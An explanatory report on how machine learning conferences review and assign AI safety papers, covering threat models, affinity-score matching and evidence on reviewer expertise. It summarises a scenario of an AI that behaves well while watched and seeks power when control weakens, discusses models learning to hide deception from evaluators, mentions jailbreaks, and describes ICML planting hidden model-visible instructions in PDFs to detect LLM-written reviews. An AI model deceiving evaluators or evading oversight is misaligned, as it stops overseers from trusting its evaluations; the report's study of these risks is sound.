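# Can Machine Learning Reviewers Judge AI Safety Papers? Reviewer Expertise and the Relevance of Threat Models

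## What must a reviewer judge in a safety paper?

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. Many computer science conferences review full papers, not just abstracts, and researchers often rank a conference paper as high as a journal article or higher. AI safety research, which studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, mostly goes to the large machine learning conferences if it goes through peer review at all. These conferences may assign a safety paper to a general reviewer, meaning one who works in machine learning but not on the risk that the paper studies.

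A safety paper centres on a safety claim, which is a statement that some method makes a system less likely to cause harm, or that a system shows a dangerous tendency. The reviewer has to decide whether the method is sound and whether the risk is real. The reviewer also has to decide two questions that are easier to overlook: whether the experiment resembles the way the harm would come about, and whether the result holds outside the experiment.

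### From submission to decision

ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, publishes detailed instructions for its reviewers, and its 2026 conference can serve as an example of the review process in general. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment there on reviewers' use of language models. It reports that the conference received 24,661 submissions, up from 6,538 in 2023, and had 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs. The conference accepted 26.6% of the papers. An area chair is a senior researcher who weighs the reviews of a paper and recommends acceptance or rejection. Some reviewers had submitted papers themselves, and the conference required them to review in return.

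Reviewers name their areas of expertise and "bid" on abstracts that interest them, and the organisers use the bids when matching papers to reviewers. The area chair checks that each paper has four qualified reviewers and can look for replacements by affinity score, which estimates how well a reviewer's past papers match the submission. The reviewers then had four weeks, from 12 February to 12 March, to read the paper and write their reviews separately. They must read the main text but may skip the supplementary material. Main-track papers received about 3.8 reviews each, based on the totals Kim and colleagues report.

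From 24 March the authors could respond, the reviewers could follow up, and the authors could answer once more, with a limit of 5,000 characters each time. The reviewers and area chair also discussed the paper privately. The area chair then wrote a meta-review summarizing the reasons for the recommendation. A senior area chair supervised this work, the program chairs made the final decisions, and authors heard the result on 30 April. Other conferences vary this process. AAAI's *Main Technical Track*, the 2027 call for papers of another large AI conference, describes two phases, with no author response for papers rejected in the first.

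ICML tells area chairs not to rely on average scores alone. Its suggested rejection template gives up to three major reasons, supported by arguments from the reviews or by the area chair's own explanation. Area chairs may add an argument from their own reading of the paper, but they must distinguish it from the reviewers' arguments, and they need especially solid reasoning to go against the reviewers' consensus. So a doubt about whether a paper's risk is real will usually affect the decision only if one of about four reviewers thinks to raise it.

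### What the ICML form covers

Main-track reviewers at ICML rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4. They also give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6, whose scores the form describes roughly as follows.

| Score | Verdict | Kind of paper |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Strong accept | Flawless technique, exceptional impact on at least one area of AI, strong evaluation and reproducibility, no open ethical questions |
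| 5 | Accept | Solid technique, high impact on a sub-area of AI or moderate-to-high impact on more than one area, good evaluation and reproducibility, no open ethical questions |
| 4 | Weak accept | Solid technique and an advance that others will probably build on, but weaknesses such as limited evaluation |
| 3 | Weak reject | Clear merits, but weaknesses that outweigh them; needs revision |
| 2 | Reject | For instance technical flaws, weak evaluation, poor reproducibility, ethical questions only partly answered, or writing too poor to follow |
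| 1 | Strong reject | For instance well-known results, unanswered ethical questions, or no recognisable contribution |

The mean score in Kim and colleagues' main comparison was about 3.3. A typical paper therefore falls between the two middle verdicts, and one more objection may well decide which one it gets.

No field on the main-track form mentions threat models or whether a risk is real. The closest is significance, which includes whether the paper addresses "an important or relevant problem". The limitations field covers "potential negative societal impact", but this means harm the work might cause, whereas the case for a safety paper rests on harm it might prevent. Under soundness, reviewers consider whether the evidence supports the claims, and ICML's general advice is to also check whether the experiments test the hypotheses. This is close to construct validity, which is whether a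 test measures the property it is said to measure. The separate form for position papers, which argue for a view, lists "risks" among the things that can make a position important.

The review form doesn't prompt reviewers to consider whether a threat model is realistic, though a reviewer who finds one unrealistic can still say so under strengths and weaknesses. The confidence score, from 1 to 5, doesn't show who has considered it, because its wording concerns familiarity with related work and how carefully the reviewer checked the details. A reviewer who knows the literature on training methods thoroughly could enter a 5 on a paper about deceptive AI without considering how the deception would hurt anyone.

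ICML's review form is understandably general, because it had to serve 23,918 main-track papers on every topic in the field. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) contains a more specific questionnaire on existential risk, which roughly means risk to the survival of humanity. Researchers use it to state how their work is meant to reduce that risk, which hazards or failure modes it affects directly, and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. The questionnaire is for researchers examining their own contribution, not for reviewers scoring someone else's.

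### Two senses of "threat model"

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "threat model" for two different things.

In computer security, a threat model describes an attacker, and this report calls it an attack threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper is about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The attacker may want to cause any error or a particular one. Someone who writes malware, for example, only wants the detector to classify it as harmless. The threat model must limit the attacker's capabilities, because no defence against adversarial examples works if the attacker can rewrite the model itself. Researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

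The point of all this is to make a claim testable. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model a proposed defence is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, applies the argument to measurements: attack success rates mean something only under a defined threat model, and nobody can directly compare rates across different ones. Once the attacker's limits are clear, a common measure of robustness is

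$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

where *x* is an input, *y* its correct answer, *f* the model and *L* the size of the error. For every input one takes the worst altered version *x′* that lies within a distance ε of the original, and then averages over inputs. An ordinary benchmark leaves out the maximum and simply averages the error on unaltered inputs.

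The two calculations diverge when failures are rare. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who finds the right input can cause it at will.

Alignment research is the part of AI safety concerned with whether AI systems pursue the goals their designers intended. In this field, a threat model, or risk threat model, is an account of how AI systems come to cause a given harm. Dougherty and Pfau, in *Threat Models (AI)*, call it a story of how a particular risk plays out. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides it into a development model of how people come to build very powerful AI and a risk model of how that AI leads to catastrophe.

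*Threat Model Literature Review* summarises several of these accounts, including one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In her account, companies race to train a general model with human feedback on a wide range of tasks, and take only the obvious precautions. The model becomes a capable planner and learns how its developers train it and what its evaluators look for. It behaves well while they are in control and seeks power when their control weakens. This account has no outside attacker and no ε, but its details still matter. A speaker in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* points out that the threat model for a misaligned AI is very different depending on whether the AI is on a lone server in the Bahamas, deployed by a company to a million people, or in use throughout a major military.

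A general reviewer has no agreed version of any of this to look up. Shah writes in his slides that development models are crucial if solutions are to apply to real systems, but that the field does not yet have compelling examples. According to the literature review, the accounts it covers also have gaps. For example, Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI lacks a development model, which makes it hard to derive concrete research questions from it.

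A reader trained in one sense can easily misjudge a paper that relies on the other. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) offer an analogy in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number computed from the text, so that Bob can detect damage from noise on the line. The checksum doesn't help against an eavesdropper who alters the message and computes a new checksum. But if it was meant to detect noise, a reviewer who rejected it for that reason would misjudge the work despite having the facts right.

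In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) say that critics use successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) to dismiss language model safety measures that do reduce accidental harm. Some readers make the opposite mistake. When told that a jailbroken model will explain how to build a bomb, they reply that the attack is no real hazard because the instructions are naive and impractical. For a security researcher, refusal is a property the system was supposed to keep, so its failure is worth studying before models become more capable.

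Carlini and colleagues say that attack papers should judge a defence under the threat model it states, a rule that would suit reviewers too. An attack that succeeds outside that threat model is useful research, but it doesn't refute the defence's claim. But stating a threat model does not make it realistic. Carlini and colleagues concede that small changes to pixels, the usual threat model for images, poorly match real-world threats. They also concede that attackers may have little financial reason to fool a self-driving car, a threat that papers often repeat. So a paper can have a precise attack threat model but little threat-model relevance, which is the degree to which its result bears on a harm that could plausibly happen.

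Deception by AI systems doesn't fit well into either security or safety. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, says that security protects a system from its surroundings, while safety protects the surroundings from the system. In Cotra's account, the system endangers people, but it also works against the people testing it. A security researcher can then fairly demand a worst-case test, even though the paper describes no outside attacker. If the deceptive answers are ordinary training errors, the same demand may be irrelevant. The reviewer has to know which threat model applies before deciding whether to require the test.

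### The four judgements on an invented paper

In a hypothetical paper, researchers train one small language model with a new method, and the share of deceptive answers on one test set falls from 30% to 5%. They present the method as a way to make AI systems less deceptive.

General reviewers know the machine learning and statistics needed to judge whether the method is sound. They can ask whether the comparison model was trained equally carefully, whether the authors tuned their method on the test questions, and how often two people agreed that an answer was deceptive. Chance probably doesn't explain the lower rate. If the test set held 200 questions, sampling error would leave the new rate between about 3% and 9%, still far below 30%.

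To judge whether the risk is real, a reviewer needs to know how companies build and use AI systems, and to understand the harm itself. Khlaaf distinguishes a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm, from a risk, which also includes the probability and severity of that harm. A model that can give deceptive answers is a hazard. The risk might be that a chatbot misleads a customer about a refund, which a reviewer could check against the record of existing products. Or it might be that a system conceals its aims from its developer, in which case the reviewer has to weigh an argument about future systems. Khlaaf treats estimating such likelihoods as an open problem, so two careful reviewers could accept every number in the paper and still disagree about whether the risk is real.

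A reviewer needs both kinds of knowledge to judge whether the set-up matches the route to harm. In Cotra's account, a model deceives because it understands its own situation. The small model may have no such understanding, and its "deceptive" answers may be plain errors, or flattery it picked up from human feedback. The result could still matter for the customer with the refund. As evidence about the concealment story, it might mislead, because a model that had learned to hide deception from its evaluators would also show a fall from 30% to 5%. *Threat Model Literature Review* lists as a strength of Cotra's account that it highlights why progress in fixing the behaviour of current systems may lead to overconfidence. A reviewer who doesn't know the argument will probably read the drop as simply good news.

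Finally, a reviewer must judge generalisation, which is whether a safety claim holds for models, settings and attackers that the paper did not test. This takes experience of how behaviour changes with a model's size and training, and some idea of where people will use the system. Khlaaf compares the problem to a self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather, which doesn't make it safe on city roads or in a storm. The invented authors have likewise tested only a narrow set of conditions. The effect of their remaining 5% also depends on the setting. Users who encounter it at random see a sixfold improvement, but someone who can find the questions behind it may get a deceptive answer nearly every time.

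The ICML scale doesn't specify how much a reviewer should lower the paper's score for using only one test set and one small model. The form gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a weakness in a paper that still earns a 4, and lists "weak evaluation" among the grounds for a 2. This paper's evaluation could fit either description, and a reviewer who has no view on whether the result would generalize has little basis for choosing between them.

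## Who is assigned to review a safety paper?

Whether a safety paper gets a reviewer who has such a view depends largely on software, because the conferences have grown too big for anyone to match papers and reviewers by hand. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind AAAI's 2026 conference, where the first phase alone involved 22,495 papers and 24,854 reviewers. The software scores how well each reviewer is likely to suit each paper, then searches for the set of pairings with the highest total score.

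### Text, bids and subject areas

The estimate is the affinity score. At AAAI 2026 it started from a text score between 0 and 1, which a text-similarity model produced by comparing the submission with the reviewer's past work on OpenReview, a website that many machine learning conferences use to run their reviewing. The reviewer's bid then changed this score:

$$S_{p,r} = t_{p,r}^{\,b}$$

Here *t* is the text score of reviewer *r* for paper *p*, and the exponent *b* depends on the bid. Since *t* is at most 1, a smaller exponent gives a higher score.

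| Bid | Exponent | Affinity score if the text score is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Willing | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| In a pinch | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| No bid | 1 | 0.50 |
| Not willing | 20 | about 0.000001 |

Bids strongly affect a reviewer's score under this rule. A reviewer with a text score of only 0.1 who bids "eager" ends up at 0.56, ahead of someone with 0.5 who didn't bid. Of the 16,010 reviewers who made at least one positive bid, more than half received only papers they had bid on. Bidding is therefore a good way for a safety researcher in the pool to get safety papers, provided they find them among more than 20,000 submissions.

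Cui and colleagues realised that the text model missed some information about a paper's field, so for the second phase they replaced the text score with a mix of 70% text similarity and 30% subject-area match. This change came too late for papers that AAAI had rejected after the first phase, which may have included some safety papers.

### Maximising the total

Given the scores, the standard method, which AAAI still used in 2025, solves this problem:

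$$\max_x \sum_{p,r} x_{p,r}\,S_{p,r} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r x_{p,r}=\ell_p,\quad \sum_p x_{p,r}\le \ell_r,\quad x_{p,r}\in\{0,1\}$$

The variable *x* is 1 if reviewer *r* gets paper *p* and 0 otherwise. Each paper needs exactly ℓₚ reviewers, and no reviewer takes more than ℓᵣ papers. Each paper in the first phase of AAAI 2026 got one senior committee member and three ordinary reviewers.

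The total is a plain sum and doesn't account for what a particular paper needs. Three reviewers who score 0.8 each have a higher total than two at 0.8 and one at 0.7, even if the reviewer at 0.7 is the only one who knows the risk.

The standard method is also easy to exploit. Two authors can agree to bid on each other's papers and have a good chance of getting them. In August 2026 AAAI (2026) told its community that it had received reports, with supporting evidence, of people apparently trying to coordinate such swaps outside the bidding system. For the 2026 conference, Cui and colleagues had already changed the problem to

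$$\max_x \sum_{p,r} S_{p,r}\,f(x_{p,r}) + \sum_k O_k(x), \qquad 0\le x_{p,r}\le Q$$

Now *x* is the probability that the reviewer gets the paper, and *Q* is its upper limit. If *Q* were 0.5, two colluding authors could never be more than 50% sure of a given pairing. The function *f* is concave, so each increase in a pairing's probability adds less than the one before, and the solution spreads probability over several good reviewers. The terms *O* favour reviewers from different parts of the world and penalise both swaps and assigning past coauthors to review the same paper.

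Compared with the standard method, this cut the number of swaps in the first phase from 950 to zero and the number of coauthor pairs from 1,028 to 158. It kept 97.2% of what Cui and colleagues call assignment quality, but that is the sum of the affinity scores and doesn't measure whether the reviewers understood the papers. The coauthor penalty may also work slightly against small fields, where specialists have often written together and would now be less likely to review the same paper, though Cui and colleagues did not examine this.

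### How well do affinity scores track expertise?

In the best-known test of reviewer assignment algorithms, *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023) asked 58 computer science researchers to recall papers by other people that they had read in the past year and rate how qualified they were to review each one, from 1 to 5 in quarter-point steps. This gave 477 ratings. Given two papers rated by the same person, an algorithm then had to predict which one that person was better qualified to review.

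In easy pairs, the researcher had rated one paper 4 or higher and the other 2 or lower, where a rating of 2 or lower meant they could not reliably judge the paper overall. The algorithms got 12% to 30% of these pairs wrong. They got 36% to 43% wrong on hard pairs, where both ratings were at least 4 but differed. Random guessing would get 50% wrong. TPMS, a simple method that compares word frequencies and gives rare words more weight, did about as well as the best neural network when TPMS had the full text of the papers.

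These error rates may be somewhat too high, because Stelmakh and colleagues asked for papers that might trick an algorithm. Their instructions give the example of a paper on the theory of information dissemination in social networks. A naive comparison of words might send it to an information theorist, who may know nothing about the subject. The sample is also small, and about 40% of it came from Carnegie Mellon.

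A bigger limitation is that the test compares two papers for one reviewer, whereas a conference also has to compare reviewers for one paper. In *RATE*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected newer data that allow both comparisons. They used a loose text-similarity filter to find researchers whose publications resembled a recent AI paper, then emailed them and asked them to rate their expertise on that paper after reading its title and abstract. Even so, 29% of the 1,055 ratings were in the bottom two of the five levels, and only 43% were in the top two.

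Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, compared ten methods using these ratings and the older dataset. Their own method did best, ordering about 78% of pairs correctly on average. It picked the more expert of two reviewers for one paper 75% of the time, compared with 66% for TPMS, while two general-purpose language models did no better than chance. This second test had only about 150 pairs, so small differences between methods mean little. Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of their study, also found that off-the-shelf language models did worse than specialised algorithms.

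Astronomers got a similar result with applications for telescope time. In *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers*, Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues (2026) checked whether each method would rank a member of the applying team among the 25 best reviewers for the team's own proposal. Matching by word frequency did so for 79.5% of proposals, and the language model GPT-4o mini did so for 51.5%. They think that a subfield's fine-grained vocabulary identifies its experts, and that language models blur it. But Stelmakh and colleagues object to this kind of test in general, because it is easier to find the person who wrote a text than to find someone who can judge a stranger's work.

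Yang and colleagues also explain why a high affinity score can be misleading. Suppose a paper proposes a new training algorithm and tests it on standard benchmarks. A benchmark specialist and an optimisation expert may both match the paper, and a single score may not distinguish them, although the optimisation expert is the one who can judge the contribution. Their method has a language model list three to six kinds of expertise that a paper requires and give extra weight to one or two core ones. For a safety paper, the list could include knowledge of the risk, but they did not test this. All of the evidence here comes from computer science or astronomy in general, not from safety papers as a group. It mostly measures how well people think they know a paper, and, as with ICML's confidence score, that need not include knowing the risk.

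### Who is in the pool

The software can only choose among the people who are available. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026) reports that AAAI 2026 had nearly 26,000 submitted papers, about 70,000 authors and more than 28,000 committee members. These totals exceed the first-phase figures from Cui and colleagues, perhaps because some papers and people dropped out before the matching. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 21,000 submissions for NeurIPS 2025 and more than 10,000 each for ICLR 2025 and ICML 2025, which are also large machine learning conferences.

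Conferences recruit some reviewers by requiring authors to review. At AAAI 2026, one of the three ordinary reviewers on every paper was a "reciprocal" reviewer recruited this way. This requirement brings in reviewers from each field roughly in proportion to its submissions, and most AAAI submissions were in machine learning and computer vision. It doesn't reach safety researchers who publish reports and blog posts but submit no papers. Cui and colleagues also found slightly higher affinity scores in subject areas with more submissions, which they attributed to a denser pool of suitable reviewers. They don't give a separate figure for safety.

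Some reviewers put in little effort, as ICML found in 2026 when it enforced its rules on language models. Policy A banned reviewers from using language models, while Policy B allowed them to use the models to understand papers and polish reviews. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen Policy A or said that either policy was fine. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how ICML checked for violations. The organisers hid an instruction in each PDF, visible to a language model but not to a human reader, to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by accident, and a person checked every match.

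The check flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reciprocal reviewer had broken the ban. The number of reciprocal reviewers for those papers was first listed in the announcement as 506, but Agarwal and colleagues corrected it to 398 on 26 March. The other 108 flagged reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

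The true number of violations is probably higher, since the trick mainly catches people who upload the PDF and paste the answer. Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the flagged reviews. The practical effect on other papers was that some lost a reviewer midway, and the area chair might have had to find another at short notice.

### What counts as safety

Subject areas could in principle correct for a weak text score, but "safety" covers many kinds of work. AAAI's topic list for its 2027 conference has more than 200 entries in 17 areas, from which authors choose one primary topic and up to five secondary ones. Four common kinds of safety paper would each fit several entries.

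| Subject of the paper | Topics that could fit |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Adversarial Learning & Robustness; AI Evaluation, Auditing & Red Teaming; Safety, Ethics, Bias & Fairness |
| Fairness | Bias, Fairness & Equity; Ethics, Bias, Fairness & Privacy; Safety, Ethics, Bias & Fairness |
| Privacy | Privacy & Security; Ethics, Bias, Fairness & Privacy |
| Alignment | AI Alignment & Oversight; Agentic Safety, Security & Alignment; Post-Training, Fine-Tuning & Model Alignment |

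A researcher who measures whether a chatbot treats men and women differently could reasonably choose "Safety, Ethics, Bias & Fairness", and so could one who studies whether models conceal their aims. Neither is necessarily qualified to judge the other's threat model. The fairness researcher may never have considered why a model would behave differently when it is being evaluated, and the alignment researcher may not know how lenders or employers use the systems in a fairness paper. Li and colleagues also use a single category for safety and fairness in their breakdown of ICLR 2025 papers.

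Papers with an attack threat model and papers with a risk threat model also share vocabulary, such as "adversarial", "red teaming" and "alignment". If Amado Olivo and colleagues are right that distinctive words identify a subfield's experts, text matching should be less reliable for AI safety papers than for astronomy papers.

AAAI advises authors to start with the area that describes a paper's methodological focus. This makes sense for most papers, since someone has to check the method, but it can keep a safety paper from reviewers who know the risk. Adding the risk as a secondary topic helps only if the pool includes such reviewers and they can take another paper. AAAI also warns that an expert in the secondary topic may find the contribution simple and give it a low rating. This could happen when an author lists the risk first and the training method second.

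### An invented case

In this example, the hypothetical paper on training a small model to give fewer deceptive answers has two open reviewer places and three candidates. Their scores follow the first-phase formula of AAAI 2026, but the candidates and their text scores are made up.

| Candidate | Past work on OpenReview | Text score | Bid | Affinity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness researcher | 12 papers on bias in chatbots | 0.70 | Willing | 0.87 |
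| Training researcher | 20 papers on fine-tuning language models | 0.80 | None | 0.80 |
| Deception specialist | 2 papers on robot control | 0.35 | Eager | 0.77 |

The deception specialist has spent years studying how a model might hide its aims from its developers, but has written about it in blog posts and technical reports, which the software doesn't compare with the submission. If the paper is assigned by score, it goes to the other two. The specialist would probably ask whether the model has merely learned to hide its deception. The other two can check the method but may not think to ask this.

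This is an inference from how the mechanism works, since none of the studies above measured how often a conference passes over a risk specialist for this reason. The closest evidence comes from Stelmakh and colleagues, who found that predictions stopped improving once a reviewer's profile held about eight recent papers. Shorter profiles therefore give less accurate scores, but not always lower ones, and a specialist whose two papers were about deception could score very high.

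Small differences can also change who gets the paper. With a text score of 0.41 instead of 0.35, the specialist's eager bid would have put them ahead of the training researcher. The specialist could get the paper even with the lower score, because the software maximises the total score over all papers. Suppose each reviewer has room for one paper, and the training researcher scores 0.75 on a second paper while the specialist scores only 0.20. Giving the deception paper to the training researcher and the second paper to the specialist totals 1.00, while the reverse totals 1.52, so the specialist gets the deception paper. Randomisation might also give the specialist a chance.

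The choice of topic can matter just as much. Suppose the paper reaches the second phase, where subject area makes up 30% of the score before the bid, and a matching topic counts as 1 and any other as 0. If the authors choose "AI Alignment & Oversight", which only the specialist has listed, the specialist comes first with 0.86, ahead of the fairness researcher at 0.75 and the training researcher at 0.56. If they follow the advice to start from the method and choose "Post-Training, Fine-Tuning & Model Alignment", which only the training researcher has listed, the training researcher comes first with 0.86 and the specialist drops to last with 0.70.

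## Does a reviewer's expertise change the verdict?

Assigning the hypothetical paper to the deception specialist rather than the training researcher matters only if their verdicts would differ. The causal evidence on whether expertise changes verdicts comes from machine learning conferences as a whole, medical journals and medical research grants. None of it is about safety papers, so any conclusions about AI safety are extrapolated from other research.

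Verdicts also differ between committees with the same kind of reviewer, so one pair of contrary verdicts is very weak evidence about the effect of expertise. NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 both committees accepted 22 of 166 papers, both rejected 101, and they split over the other 43, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 the committees split over 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected if they had accepted the same share of papers at random. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%, and the 2014 figure was almost the same. When area chairs later saw the other committee's reviews, 48% of their survey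 answers called the paper borderline, with no real disagreement. In some other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

### Reviewers close to the subject

*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews 52 published experiments run inside working review systems at journals, conferences and funders. Boudreau concludes that evaluations depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know, and much less on checklists and similar aids. His strongest evidence comes from *Looking across and looking beyond the knowledge frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), an experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to proposals in a grant competition at a leading research university.

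The competition offered seed money for research on hormone-related disease. Each proposal was short, anonymous and by a single author. The organisers did not look for the best-matched reviewers but drew them at random from a broad pool of medical researchers with at least some relevant training. A librarian labelled each proposal with the standard subject keywords of the biomedical literature, and the research team compared these with the keywords on each reviewer's publications. If *u* and *v* are the two lists of keyword counts, the intellectual distance between proposal and reviewer is

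$$d = 1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 0 when the two lists have the same mix of keywords and 1 when they have none in common.

Because each proposal had many reviewers and each reviewer scored many proposals, the team could adjust for a proposal's general standing and a reviewer's general severity. After these adjustments, the reviewers whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones did (standard error 0.33), so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.5 points. For comparison, scores for the same proposal had a standard deviation of 1.7. In simulations, relying on the closest experts alone moved proposals by more than 30 places in the ranking.

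Boudreau and colleagues think close experts pick up more information from a proposal and so find more of its flaws. They say the data do not support the alternative explanation that experts mark down their rivals. The experiment can't show which scores were right, because nobody knew the true quality of the proposals. The gap in scores could arise because distant reviewers miss real flaws or because close reviewers exaggerate small ones.

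The team also measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that no earlier biomedical paper had combined. Scores rose with a little novelty and fell sharply for the most novel proposals. This pattern did not depend on how close the reviewer's expertise was to the proposal's topic. It is only a correlation, since nobody can make a proposal more novel and leave the rest of it unchanged, and the most novel proposals may have been weaker in other ways. If novelty itself lowered the scores, sending a paper about an unfamiliar threat to a specialist in a neighbouring topic may not help it much.

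In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) comes closer to testing who was right. Li studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research in the United States, and found that evaluators were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Favouritism helps strong and weak applicants alike, whereas better information widens the gap between them.

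To separate relationships from merit, Li compared applicants whose work had been cited by the same number of reviewers. An applicant cited by two reviewers might have been cited by two permanent committee members, two temporary ones, or one of each. The online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* shows that applicants' quality was statistically similar in all three cases. If applicants cited by more permanent members still do better, their quality is unlikely to be the reason.

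Li found that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, and she warns that a funder who insists on impartial evaluators may end up with worse decisions. This supports using insiders, but not very strongly. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li also tells Love that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. Safety researchers who expect reviewers to misunderstand them could likewise stop submitting, and comparing submitted papers would not reveal this.

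The two studies report biases in opposite directions. An earlier draft of *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) reports that evaluators favoured projects in their own area, while the close reviewers in the seed-grant competition were harsher. Anonymity in the seed-grant competition may explain some of the difference, because reviewers can only favour a familiar applicant if they recognise them. NeurIPS also hides authors' names, so the seed-grant competition is the better comparison in that respect. But a reviewer can still favour a topic without knowing who wrote the paper, and in a small field the authors may be easy to guess.

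### Adding one specialist

A conference is more likely to add one specialist to a panel than to replace the whole panel. Medical journals have tried this in trials that Boudreau describes in detail. Cobo and colleagues (2007) studied 115 manuscripts at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*, some of which were randomly assigned an extra reviewer with statistical training. During review, these manuscripts improved by 5.5 points more than the others (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7) on a scale of reporting quality where the average submission started at 84.5.

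In 2025 Rethlefsen and colleagues reported a larger trial at three journals of the BMJ group. They randomised 400 articles that reviewed existing evidence, and for half of them the editors also invited a librarian specialising in literature searches to review them. Editors rejected more of the articles in that half at the first decision, by 13.8 percentage points (3.9 to 23.8). Among the revised articles, 6.6% of those with a librarian invited met every reporting criterion, compared with 2.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Rethlefsen and colleagues concluded that the librarians had not measurably improved reporting. Boudreau disagrees, because the librarians had clearly affected the decisions, and the extra rejections may have removed the worst searches before anyone scored the revisions. His reading is the relevant one for whether expertise changes the verdict.

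Both trials added the specialist to the other reviewers, so some of the effect may come from having an extra reviewer of any kind. Statisticians and search specialists can also rely on fairly settled standards. A specialist in deceptive AI can apply such standards to a paper's statistics but mostly not to its account of how the harm would happen.

The specialist also has to persuade the other reviewers. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators scored 97 projects, saw other evaluators' scores, and could then change their own. They were more likely to lower their score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. Whether the other evaluators came from a similar field made no measurable difference. If conference discussions work the same way, a specialist who spots a flaw will probably persuade the others, but one who alone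 believes the threat is real will find that harder and may give in to them.

### Experiments at machine learning conferences

The evidence from AI conferences is closer to safety papers in subject but says less about verdicts. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, looked at how AAAI matched 8,450 papers to 3,145 senior reviewers for its 2022 conference. As in 2026, AAAI had assigned reviewers partly at random, here with no pairing more than 52% likely. Saveski and colleagues used this randomness to estimate what other matching rules would have achieved. They weighted each review by

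$$W=\frac{P_B}{P_A}$$

where *P_A* is the probability of the pairing under the actual rule and *P_B* its probability under the alternative. If a pairing had a 25% chance and would have had a 50% chance under the other rule, its review counts twice. Some pairings could never have occurred under the actual rule, and for these they had to estimate the outcome or put bounds on it.

The outcome was how reviewers rated their own expertise on the paper, from 0 to 5. Rules that gave text similarity little weight relative to subject areas assigned reviewers with less expertise. AAAI had given text similarity 75% of the weight, and it was unclear whether a higher weight would have helped. The randomisation reduced expertise only slightly. Saveski and colleagues also compared pairings where one was at least as good as the other on text, subject area and bid, and better on at least one of them. In 24%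 of these, the reviewer with the better match reported less expertise. The study shows that organisers can get somewhat more expert reviewers by changing a formula, but it did not examine whether those reviewers scored papers differently.

In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested reviewers with little experience at ICML 2020. They had 134 people, nearly all students or recent graduates of five American universities, write a trial review, and invited the best 52 to review for the conference. These novices got a mentor and three papers each. Most would not have met ICML's usual requirements for volunteer reviewers.

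| Average | Novices | Main pool |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating of expertise (1–4) | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Own rating of confidence (1–4) | 3.05 | 3.03 |
| Initial score for the paper (1–6) | 3.34 | 3.25 |
| Length of review in characters | 4,759 | 2,858 |
| Area chair's rating of the review (1–3) | 2.26 | 2.08 |

The novices considered themselves less expert than the experienced reviewers but were just as confident, and the small difference between the two groups' average scores for papers could be chance. But similar averages don't prove that the two groups liked the same papers. The comparison also wasn't randomised. Stelmakh and colleagues had picked the novices for their good reviews, and the novices had fewer papers to review, which were closer to their own work.

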